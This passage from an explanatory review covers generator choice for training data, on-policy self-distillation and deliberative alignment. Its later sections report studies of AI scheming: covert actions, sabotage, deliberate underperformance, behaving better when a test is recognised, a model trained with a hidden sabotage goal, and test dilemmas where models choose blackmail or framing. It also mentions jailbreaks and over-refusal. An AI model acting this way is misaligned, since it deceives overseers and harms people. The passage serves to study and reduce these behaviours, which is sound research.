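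The 72B generator won on Dyck Languages because it solved 90 of the 150 training questions, while the 14B generator solved only 49. But each had one attempt per question, and the smaller model could have made five attempts with the compute the larger one used for one. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, five attempts would solve 1 − (101/150)⁵ = 86% of the questions, or about 129. This is the best case, because questions differ in difficulty and extra attempts help little with those the model can hardly ever solve. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not run this comparison, so it is unknown whether the smaller generator would have caught up.

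The results of the proof experiments fell far short of that best case. o4-mini solved 6% of the tasks with ten attempts per task and 15% with a hundred. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved 46% with a hundred attempts.

Those experiments also let us compare newer models at equal cost. A hundred attempts cost an average of $3.39 per task with o4-mini and $8.04 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about eight cents for each Sonnet attempt. Sonnet solved 26% of the tasks on its first attempt, while o4-mini solved 15% with a hundred attempts, at about forty times the cost. Sonnet was therefore far better value, despite its higher price per token.

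After training, however, a hundred attempts by the small model cost 17 cents and solved 39% of the tasks, as many as Sonnet solved in ten attempts for about 80 cents. A specialized small model can therefore be a cheaper source of further training data, although this one had first learned from Sonnet. Faulty reasoning is less of a problem here than in mathematics, because Verus checks the proof itself and not only a final answer. The researchers still had to exclude tricks that pass the check without proving anything, such as adding a loop that never ends.

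### Conditions that change the result

Training on data from a strong generator can make a learner worse at tasks it already does well. On an object-counting task from BIG-Bench Hard, the 7B learner scored 82% before training and between 40% and 56% afterwards, whichever of the four Qwen generators it learned from. Data from Claude Sonnet had a similar effect on easy proofs. On a set of 150 short programs, the share the learner solved at the first attempt fell from 57% to 18% after it trained on Sonnet's data. With a hundred attempts, the share fell only from 79% to 75%.

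A generator's skill on the task itself matters more than its general reasoning ability. QwQ is the stronger reasoner in general, but on Dyck Languages it answered 40.4% of questions correctly, while Qwen2.5-32B answered 58.8%. Accordingly, the 1.5B learner averaged 19% over three runs with QwQ as the generator and 40% with Qwen2.5-32B. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest as a rough guide that a generator's advantage becomes decisive when it supplies about 1.3 times as many correct examples as the other generator, but they base this on very few tasks.

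The learner size at which a stronger generator becomes better than a weaker one varies with the task and with how the generators differ. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the change came at about three billion parameters when the generators differed in size, and between three and seven billion when they differed in solution length. On BIG-Bench Hard, it came between 0.5 and 1.5 billion when the generators differed in size. There was no such change for solution length, since even the 0.5B learner did slightly better with QwQ's long solutions (49.1%) than with shorter ones (46.9%).

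A difference in style can cancel the benefit of a strong teacher, depending on how the learner uses the teacher's help. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied teachers that write no rationales and only score the learner's attempts. The learner was a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the teacher was an 8B Qwen3 model that reasons differently. Before training, the learner averaged 31.7% on ten mathematics benchmarks. Training it to imitate the teacher's token probabilities raised the average to 35.3%, while reinforcement learning without a teacher raised it to 36.9%.

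Wang and colleagues then used the teacher only to decide which tokens in a successful attempt get the most credit. For each token, they divided the teacher's probability by the learner's. They limited extreme ratios and divided each by the geometric mean for the whole attempt, so that the weights depend only on how the ratios compare with one another. If the ratios for three tokens are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, their geometric mean is 0.4 and the weights become 2, 1 and 0.5. Every token in an attempt with a below-average reward kept a weight of 1, because a larger weight there would penalize the learner for choosing tokens to which the teacher gives a relatively high probability. With this method, the same teacher raised the learner to 40.0%. The researchers still report failures with teachers whose reasoning is overly compressed.

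Finally, the best generator depends on how much the learner will be allowed to write when it is used. When Kajitsuka and colleagues cut answers off at 128 tokens, the 7B learner scored 50.1% after training on short solutions and 47.5% after training on long ones. Under the same limit, the 3B learner scored 1.6 points higher with short solutions, but with a 1,024-token limit it did slightly better with long ones.

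## A model taught by a copy that sees the solution

When STaR gives a model the answer as a hint, the model writes a rationale. On-policy self-distillation instead gives the solution to a copy of the model. The model attempts the problem without the solution, the copy only scores the attempt, token by token, and training moves the model towards those scores. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to competition mathematics.

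### From an attempt to an update

The training data consists of problems with worked solutions. Each problem goes through four steps:

1. The learner sees only the problem and writes an attempt, which the program cuts off after about a thousand tokens.
2. The copy's prompt contains the problem, the solution and an instruction to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way. The program places the learner's attempt after this prompt, as if the copy had written it.
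3. At every point in the attempt, both models assign a probability to each token that could come next.
4. Training changes the learner's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's. The copy keeps the weights the model had before training.

Zhao and colleagues still call this rationalization, because the copy has to relate the solution to what the learner wrote. But the copy does this while calculating the probabilities, without writing a rationale that a person could read or a filter could reject.

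Write s for the solution, ẑ for the learner's attempt, θ for the learner's weights and θ₀ for the copy's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,s)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat z\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat z|}\sum_{n} D\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s,\hat z_{<n})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat z_{<n})\big)\right]$$

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A common choice is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the copy gives token v the probability q(v) and the learner gives it p(v), then

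$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

One problem in the paper is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. Suppose the learner has written "6x +" and could continue correctly with "2" or wrongly with "5". The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Learner | Copy | Contribution to D | Learner after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.529 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.104 | 0.25 |
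| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.035 | 0.08 |

The contributions add up to 0.39. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, Robert and Qader (2026) derive the direction of the update. A model gives every token a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes each score in proportion to the copy's probability minus the learner's. Here the score for "2" goes up by 0.40 and the score for "5" goes down by 0.35, which gives the last column. A real update is much smaller, and it changes weights that all tokens share. The example also leaves out a cap on how much any one token can add to D.

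Other versions change what the copy sees. In SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), by Hübotter and colleagues, the copy can see an error message from running the learner's program, and its weights may gradually move toward the learner's. Shenfeld and colleagues show the copy a demonstration.

### A score for every token

STaR's answer filter gives one verdict on a whole attempt, including any correct steps in a failed one. Self-distillation can be written in the same reinforcement learning terms, but with a separate reward for each token the learner wrote:

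$$a_n=\log p_{\theta_0}(\hat z_n\mid x,s,\hat z_{<n})-\log p_\theta(\hat z_n\mid x,\hat z_{<n})$$

In the example, writing "5" gets a reward of log(0.05/0.40) = −2.08, and writing "2" gets log(0.90/0.50) = 0.59. The tokens before the mistake also get their own rewards, so the learner can still learn from a problem it always fails. STaR and GRPO get no signal from such a problem unless they add hints. But Zhao and colleagues warn that the copy's scores are useless if the model can't understand the problem even with the solution.

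This reward depends only on the token the learner chose. The loss above compares the probabilities of all tokens and worked slightly better. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with that loss solved 84.1% of the 2025 AIME problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 82.1% when trained with the single-token reward.

Self-distillation never checks the learner's final answer, but it needs a full solution for each problem, whereas STaR needs only a reference answer. The solutions in these experiments came from OpenThoughts, a public collection whose reasoning was written by a more powerful model. The method therefore doesn't need a stronger model to score the attempts, but these experiments did rely on one for the solutions.

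### Results against fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO and with ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions. The table shows average accuracy (%) across four sets of competition problems.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 28.8 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| 4B | 48.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
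| 8B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.2 |

Self-distillation beat fine-tuning at all three model sizes and GRPO at two of them, by about a point. Zhao and colleagues report that it also generated four to eight times fewer tokens, because it made one short attempt per problem while GRPO made eight, each up to 16,000 tokens long.

The size of the gain depends on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, is tested. A separate set of results covers three of the competitions at every 25th training step. The 4B model averaged 61.2% before training and only 61.4% after 100 steps, when training ended, but picking the best checkpoint for each competition gives 63.6%. The 1.7B model started at 37.1%, ended at 42.5% and reached 43.4% with the best checkpoints. The 8B model started at 61.8%, ended at 63.4% and reached 64.8%. Training for longer than 100 steps could make performance collapse.

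*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu et al., 2026) reports a similar gap after training models of the same three sizes for 200 steps. The 4B model gained 3.15 points at its best checkpoints but 0.65 by the end. The 8B model gained 4.54 points at its best checkpoints and 3.15 by the end. Because the tests are so small, the best-checkpoint scores are partly luck.

A comparison at a fixed stopping point is less favourable to self-distillation. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models for 50 steps with self-distillation and with GRPO, using the same problems in the same order. The 1.7B model rose from 34.0% to 38.0% with self-distillation and to 37.1% with GRPO. The 8B model fell from 64.1% to 60.8% with self-distillation and to 63.4% with GRPO. On programming tasks, the two methods stayed within two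 points of each other at every size. Training the 8B model on mathematics took 2.2 GPU-hours with self-distillation and 280 with GRPO.

### Does a larger model teach itself better?

Zhao and colleagues expected larger models to gain more, since a more capable copy should make better use of the solution. They interpreted their results as supporting this. The table lists the changes in average accuracy, in percentage points, from the three sets of experiments.

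| Comparison | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, first results, over untrained model | +1.6 | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| Same, over GRPO | −0.1 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, checkpoint results, end of training | +5.4 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| Same, best checkpoints | +6.3 | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| Tian and colleagues, best checkpoints | +8.0 | +3.2 | +4.5 |
| Li and colleagues, step 50, over untrained model | +4.0 | −2.2 | −3.3 |
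| Same, over GRPO | +0.9 | −2.7 | −2.6 |

Only the first two rows fit the prediction, and even there the 8B model did no better than the 4B model. In the other rows, the smallest model did best, but it had the most room to improve because it started more than twenty points below the other two.

None of these experiments isolates the quality of the teaching. The copy and the learner start as the same model, so a larger copy always teaches a larger learner. In earlier comparisons, researchers could change the generator and keep the learner fixed.

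Li and colleagues also tested eleven models on mathematics and found that the stronger ones generally lost more accuracy. A model's earlier training also matters. When they applied self-distillation to a 4B base model that ordinary fine-tuning had brought to 34.7% accuracy, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, and only 3.4% of its responses still gave an answer in the required format.

### The model itself or an outside teacher

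In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) examined whether a small model would learn more from a larger model than from a copy of itself that sees the solution. Without training any models, they measured whether a teacher's scores would push the learner towards tokens that lead to correct answers.

For each question, they sampled 200 answers from the learner and looked at the points where the answers diverged. They then had the learner finish the answer many times from each branch and recorded how often it succeeded. If the learner gives token j the probability p_j, and choosing j leads to success with probability S_j, the ideal change to the token's raw score is proportional to

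$$p_j\,(S_j-\bar S)$$

where S̄ is the learner's average chance of success at that point. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between this ideal change and the one the teacher would cause. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

For the 0.6B Qwen3 model, a copy shown a correct solution scored 0.047 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, while outside teachers with 4 to 14 billion parameters scored 0.016 to 0.018. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, copies shown a correct solution scored 0.040 to 0.052 and the outside teachers at most 0.015. For the 1.7B model, the 8B outside teacher scored highest on BoolQ, at 0.053, followed by a copy shown a summarized solution, at 0.050. On MMLU, that copy scored 0.036 and the 8B teacher 0.017.

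The margins of error are about 0.02 to 0.04, so the 1.7B results don't show that either kind of teacher was better. The 0.6B results are more consistent but still uncertain. All the scores are close to zero and vary hugely from one token to the next, so a teacher's guidance is often unhelpful. It was more useful on failed attempts than on successful ones. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a small model can't follow a much larger model's way of reasoning but can follow a solution written in its own style.

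### What the solution adds

When a model improves after self-distillation, the solution its copy saw may not be the cause. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested this with a control in which the copy sees no solution. They collected 5,319 problems and prepared six versions of the reference for each, with the same correct answer but different amounts and forms of reasoning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,536 of the problems for 100 steps and tested it on 384 others, where the untrained model scored about 80%.

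| What the copy saw besides the problem | Average length (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| The key steps in order | 284 | 2.80 |
| A clean, polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| The full original reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

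Training with no reference produced well over half of the largest gain, and using a wrong answer as the reference worked about as well as using none. The clean solution added 1.30 points, equivalent to solving five more test problems. The 95% interval for this effect, 0.20 to 2.41, excludes zero, but the effect is not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons made. The method, key-step and summary results each come from a single training run, so their order means little.

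More reasoning did not reliably help. On three outside competitions, the model gained 4.1 points after 50 steps with no reference, 4.9 with the clean solution and only 2.3 with the full reasoning.

The content of a reference still made some difference. Two further runs replaced the clean solution or the key steps with the same kind of text from an unrelated problem, matched for length, and accuracy was about two points lower than with the originals. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, accuracy after 50 training steps was two points higher with the full reasoning than with no reference. By step 100, accuracy had fallen below its starting level with or without a reference, though it fell less with the full reasoning.

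### Where the rest of the gain came from

Qwen3 can answer directly or in a thinking mode, where it first reasons at length. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues and in the control study, the learner practised in direct mode, but the copy scored its attempts in thinking mode, and the tests also used thinking mode. Even when the copy saw no solution, it therefore assigned different probabilities from the learner, and training made the learner's direct mode more like its thinking mode. If both had used the same prompt and mode, they would have started with identical probabilities and a loss of zero.

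The two modes share their weights, so this practice can also improve the thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on problems the untrained model had never solved in four direct attempts. In thinking mode, the untrained model already solved those problems 62% of the time. This suggests that training made existing abilities easier to use and taught the model little new mathematics.

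Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion with three Qwen3 models. With the learner in direct mode and the copy in thinking mode, average accuracy in later thinking-mode tests rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the copy saw the solution, and to 55.4% when it did not. About 70% of the gain was therefore achieved without the solution. When both used thinking mode, accuracy fell to 50.7%, even though the copy saw the solution. When a direct-mode copy scored a thinking-mode learner, accuracy fell to 36.6%.

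Zhao and colleagues' own measurements also point to style. In the combination of modes they chose, the 8B copy and learner diverged far more on words such as "so", "maybe" and "wait" (0.79 per token) than on mathematical words such as "factor" and "equation" (0.06). These averages cover only ten problems.

The difference in modes can't explain every gain from a useless reference. Li and colleagues also gave the copy incorrect answers while both models used thinking mode. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 42.2% with one set of wrong answers and to 39.9% with the correct ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think, from a different model family, started at 63.5% and lost about five to seven points whether the answers were right or wrong. Robert and Qader note that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, so a gain seen only in Qwen is weak evidence that the information given to the copy caused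 it.

### How much of the solution to show

Tian and colleagues tested whether a hint can be better than a solution. A large model turned each solution into three short hints that did not state the answer: a strategy, a way of looking at the problem, and a category. For the derivative problem, these might be "apply the power rule", "find how quickly the function changes at one point" and "calculus, derivative of a polynomial". The hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the solutions.

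The full solution gave the best peak score with the 1.7B model, but the best hint beat it by 1.4 points with the 4B model and 1.6 points with the 8B model. Showing only the final answer did about as well as showing the solution at 4B and 8B, but 1.8 points worse at 1.7B. The researchers repeated the comparison with three training runs for the solution and two hints, the category and the way of looking at the problem. At 4B and 8B, both hints still scored higher than the solution on average, usually by about a point or less.

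One explanation is that a small model needs the worked steps, while a larger one can reconstruct them from a hint. A full solution might also make the copy favor one method when the learner has started on another, so the copy would give low scores to valid steps that don't appear in the solution.

Feedback on the learner's own attempt avoids that problem. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model kept the correct steps of an attempt word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. A copy of the learner shown this text taught it better than one shown the reference solution, by 5.3 points. This requires a model to write a corrected rationale, which the basic method does not.

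### Losing the habit of doubt

A model without the solution has reason to write "wait" or "let me check", since its last step may be wrong. A copy that sees the solution needs these phrases much less and gives them a lower probability. Training then makes the learner less likely to write them too, even though the learner won't have the solution when it is used.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how help affects the doubt a model expresses. They used a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and chose 100 problems that it usually failed. They had it answer them with different amounts of help and counted the uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

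| Help in the prompt | Correct (%) | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final part of the solution, without the thinking before it | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model had written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the thinking | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution, the number of doubt words fell by 95%. Much of the drop came from shorter responses, but the rate also fell, from 14 to about 5 per thousand tokens.

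The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view, which amounts to rationalization with a very detailed hint. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500. Training on 800 correct responses written without help lowered the scores only to 51.0% and 90.9%. A filter that checks final answers would have kept every response in both sets. The helped responses were also about six times shorter, so this comparison can't show whether accuracy fell because they expressed less doubt or because they were shorter in general.

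*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tried to isolate the effect by training four models on 800 of their own responses, written with expressions of doubt suppressed. All four got worse on the 2024 AIME. The largest drop was from 50.0% to 30.0%, and the others were from 13.3% to 6.7%, 16.7% to 3.3% and 16.7% to 10.0%. The test has thirty questions, so the three smaller drops are two to four questions each.

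On-policy training can do similar damage. Kim and colleagues trained the distilled model with SDPO, giving the full solution to the copy that taught it. The model's score on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Hiding the thinking part of the solution from the copy made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

In chemistry, by contrast, SDPO made responses shorter and quickly improved the training score. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of tasks. When training and test problems are similar, a model can learn a short, confident route to the answer. In competition mathematics, the model keeps meeting unfamiliar problems, where its first approach often fails and it has to notice the failure.

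Robert and Qader also cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that privileged information lowered the scores of thinking models by up to 17% but helped models trained only to follow instructions. The privileged information also reduced the number of points at which the reasoning could change direction. In the control study, gains likewise turned into losses when the learner practiced with long thinking-mode answers instead of short direct ones, while the copy and references stayed the same.

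But the drop in expressed doubt can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that every version of the reference lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "but" in both kinds of practice, although only one kind did harm. They also found that leaving these words out of the loss when the learner practised in direct mode barely changed how often the trained model used them and did not improve its accuracy.

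The copy's mode matters as well as what it sees. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 31.6% of the 4B model's direct answers contained "wait" before training. That share fell to 18.2% after training with a direct-mode copy that saw the solution, but rose to 47.0% after training with a thinking-mode copy that saw the same solution.

### Fewer problems within reach

Self-distillation can also raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to solve a problem in several attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of sixteen is. Robert and Qader report that Nicolicioiu and colleagues found self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%.

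A hypothetical example shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@16. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and a model solves each of ten hard ones in 20% of attempts. Those ten add 2 points to pass@1 and 9.7 to pass@16, because sixteen attempts at a problem nearly always include a success. If training raises the success rate to 60% on five of them and lowers it to zero on the other five, the ten add 3 points to pass@1 but only 5 to pass@16.

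In Nicolicioiu and colleagues' experiments, the copy saw a correct solution picked at random from those the model had generated. Common approaches are picked most often, so training reinforces them most, and rare approaches that also work gradually disappear. The model may then become unable to solve problems that require a rare approach.

Researchers often check for this kind of narrowing by measuring how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token. That measure would not have revealed the narrowing here, because the self-distilled model spread its probability more evenly than a model trained with GRPO, yet solved problems in fewer different ways.

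Self-distillation doesn't always narrow a model in this way. Li and colleagues measured the share of problems the learner solved at least once in eight thinking-mode attempts. That share rose slightly, from 72.2% to 73.1%, when the learner practised in direct mode with a thinking-mode copy as its teacher. It fell to 71.1% when both used thinking mode.

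## Deliberative alignment: rationales written from safety rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, introduced a method in which the extra material given to the generator is a set of written safety rules. The model writes rationales that apply the rules, then trains on those rationales without the rules in its prompt. OpenAI used this method for o1 and its other o-series models, which reason at length before they reply.

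In earlier safety training, developers used the rules only to label replies as good or bad, and the model had to infer the rules from those labels. OpenAI partly blames this for models complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) and refusing harmless ones.

### From the rules to a training example

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, using no safety data. Each request has a safety category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour.

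1. The model receives the request along with the rules for its category, and writes a rationale and a reply.
2. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the result. OpenAI discards the examples that score badly.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the remaining examples.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the rationale and reply from the request alone.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and the judge supplies the reward.

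Here is an invented example before and after step 3.

| Part | When the generator writes it | When the learner trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Do not help anyone find where a private person lives. Suggest a lawful alternative if there is one. | Deleted |
| Request | My old roommate moved away owing me $900. How can I find her new address? | Unchanged |
| Rationale | The user wants a private person's home address. The privacy rules don't let me help find it, even to collect a debt, but they tell me to suggest a lawful alternative. Small claims courts handle debts like this. | Unchanged |
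| Reply | I can't help you find her address. You could take the debt to a small claims court, where the clerk can explain how to notify someone who has moved. | Unchanged |

If s stands for the rules, the generator draws its text from one distribution and the learner has to reproduce it under another:

$$(r,y)\sim p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s,x),\qquad \max_\theta\;\log p_\theta(r,y\mid x)$$

The rationale in the example mentions privacy rules that are no longer in the prompt. To learn to produce such text, the learner has to store the content of the rules in its weights. A published sample of o1's reasoning shows the result. A user had encoded a request for a payment method the police couldn't trace. The model decoded it, wrote "Let's check the policy", worked through what it had retained of the rules on illicit behaviour, and refused.

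The judge filters examples, as the answer filter does in STaR, but it has no reference answer to compare with, so it has to decide whether a reply follows the rules. Its mistakes can let bad examples into the fine-tuning data and later reward the same faults.

### What people still supply

People write the rules, collect and categorize the requests, and choose the judge, but they don't write the rationales or example replies. Guan and colleagues argue in the full paper's introduction that not relying on people for this writing matters more as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to label the models' output. They would reserve human expertise for evaluation.

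Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, objects that the model judges its own outputs during training, so a flaw in the starting model or the set-up could become entrenched. People check the results afterwards, but he expects them to catch roughly the same problems that other methods already catch. He also distinguishes knowing the rules from applying them as the people who wrote them would want. He thinks the method helps a well-intentioned model avoid mistakes within a written framework, but would only help a badly intentioned one do the wrong thing.

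Even with a sound model, the outcome depends heavily on which behavior the rules and rewards encourage. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, which OpenAI had trained to either comply or refuse. The model gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

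For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the same way of making training examples but added a third option, a reply that gives only general, safe guidance. It also changed the reward in reinforcement learning to

$$\text{reward}=h\times s$$

where h is now a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and safe general advice with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6.

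Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The model with the new training gave safer replies when the user's purpose was unclear and about equally safe replies otherwise. Among safe replies to malicious requests, its helpfulness was higher by more than one point on a four-point scale, because it offered alternatives where the other model only refused.

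### Results with o1

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leading models of late 2024. It reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that it reached the ceiling on many of the company's hardest safety tests. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training data, because o1 also reasons before it replies and GPT-4o does not.

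In ablations that left out parts of the training, Guan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the rationales gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about the rules, and that reinforcement learning refined that reasoning. They also found that the training carried over well to unfamiliar kinds of safety prompt. Mowshowitz points out that the jailbreaks in these tests were designed for models that don't reason about rules, so attacks aimed at o1's reasoning might work better.

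### The 2025 test on covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research applied the method to scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The new rules forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and disallowed excuses such as serving a greater good. They also required the model to report violations and, if it couldn't comply with the rules, to refuse and alert a person.

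The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini on a narrow set of situations, then tested them on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The evaluations, which other researchers had built separately, included kinds of misconduct absent from training, such as sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test. The table combines the covert action rates with figures on test awareness from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

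| Share of samples (%) | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but serious cases remained. The model sometimes broke the rules without considering them, and sometimes after discussing them. In a few cases it invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

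The second row makes the first harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. The researchers edited o3's reasoning and showed that such recognition does affect its behaviour. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested, and rarer when they inserted them.

The written remarks about being tested are too rare to explain the whole improvement. Even if every sample with such a remark after training would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 points by which o3 improved, and at most 5.5 of the 8.4 points for o4-mini. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and nobody can count those cases by reading the rationales. Other training can also raise test awareness. In a separate OpenAI run of reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety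 training, the share of samples mentioning a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

On conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where a model might claim to have fixed code that it hadn't, the training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. If test awareness explained part of the improvement, we would expect a smaller effect in more realistic situations, but OpenAI measured deception differently in these conversations and doesn't know why the effect was smaller.

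Apollo Research describes two further stress tests. In the first, researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging a successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, though determined probing still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. The researchers did not make the model try to resist the training, and such resistance could have weakened the effect. In the second test, they took o4-mini after anti-scheming training and trained it further on skills such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and it began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions.

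The study depended on reading the models' reasoning, which OpenAI considers reliable only if training puts no pressure on what the model writes there. Deliberative alignment applies some pressure by design, since fine-tuning teaches the model to cite the rules. A cited rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule determined the reply, because a persuasive rationale can easily be unfaithful. GPT-5's reinforcement learning did not directly add to this pressure, because its reward models scored only the final reply.

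### Leaving the rules in the prompt

A model that recalls rules from its weights can misremember them, and developers have to retrain it when the rules change. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains a model to reason about whatever principles the prompt contains. Each training request includes a different random selection from a large pool of principles gathered from people. The method also uses fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and needs no human annotation, but the developer can supply new principles when the model is in use.

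*Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) also favours keeping the rules outside the weights. Its method lets the model decide when to look up external guidelines, and its experiments showed no benefit from putting safety rules directly into the training data. This conflicts with OpenAI's results for o1, so the value of memorized rules may depend on the model and the training that follows.

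### Training on reasons for good conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) directly compares examples of good conduct with examples that also give reasons. It uses fictional dilemmas in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept only responses in which the model resisted the temptation. In one version, they added instructions to the prompt telling the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. With these instructions, the model discussed its ethical obligations more explicitly in its responses. The researchers deleted the instructions before training, as in deliberative alignment.

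| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Harmful choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Good conduct, no added instructions | 30 | 15 |
| Good conduct, added instructions | 29 | 3 |
| Same, larger set | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Every response in the second and third rows showed good conduct, so a filter that checks only conduct would pass both sets. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. These reasons are explanations in the visible reply, because the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking. But the instructions also encouraged openness and deference to people, so explicit reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

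In the data in the last row, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Although it looked much less like the test, this data worked as well as a set 28 times larger, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Claude helped write the requests and drafted the replies, then rewrote each reply with the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles, its "constitution", in view. Leaving out this last rewrite raised the rate of harmful choices to 19%, while leaving out a rewrite of the requests raised it only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

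*Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving from a simple list of principles to a constitution that explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on generated articles about this constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in other runs the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. In a related method called model spec midtraining, researchers at Anthropic train the model on documents about the rules and the reasons for them between pretraining and fine-tuning, so that it understands the principles before it sees examples of them.

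OpenAI has found less benefit from this kind of training. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on documents portraying aligned or misaligned AIs. The documents made no detectable difference in tests where the model acted as an agent, and further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents in every unfamiliar kind of test. OpenAI used a published dataset, while Anthropic wrote its documents around its own constitution, so the different results could come from the documents as well as from the training that followed.

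### Stronger generators and different judges

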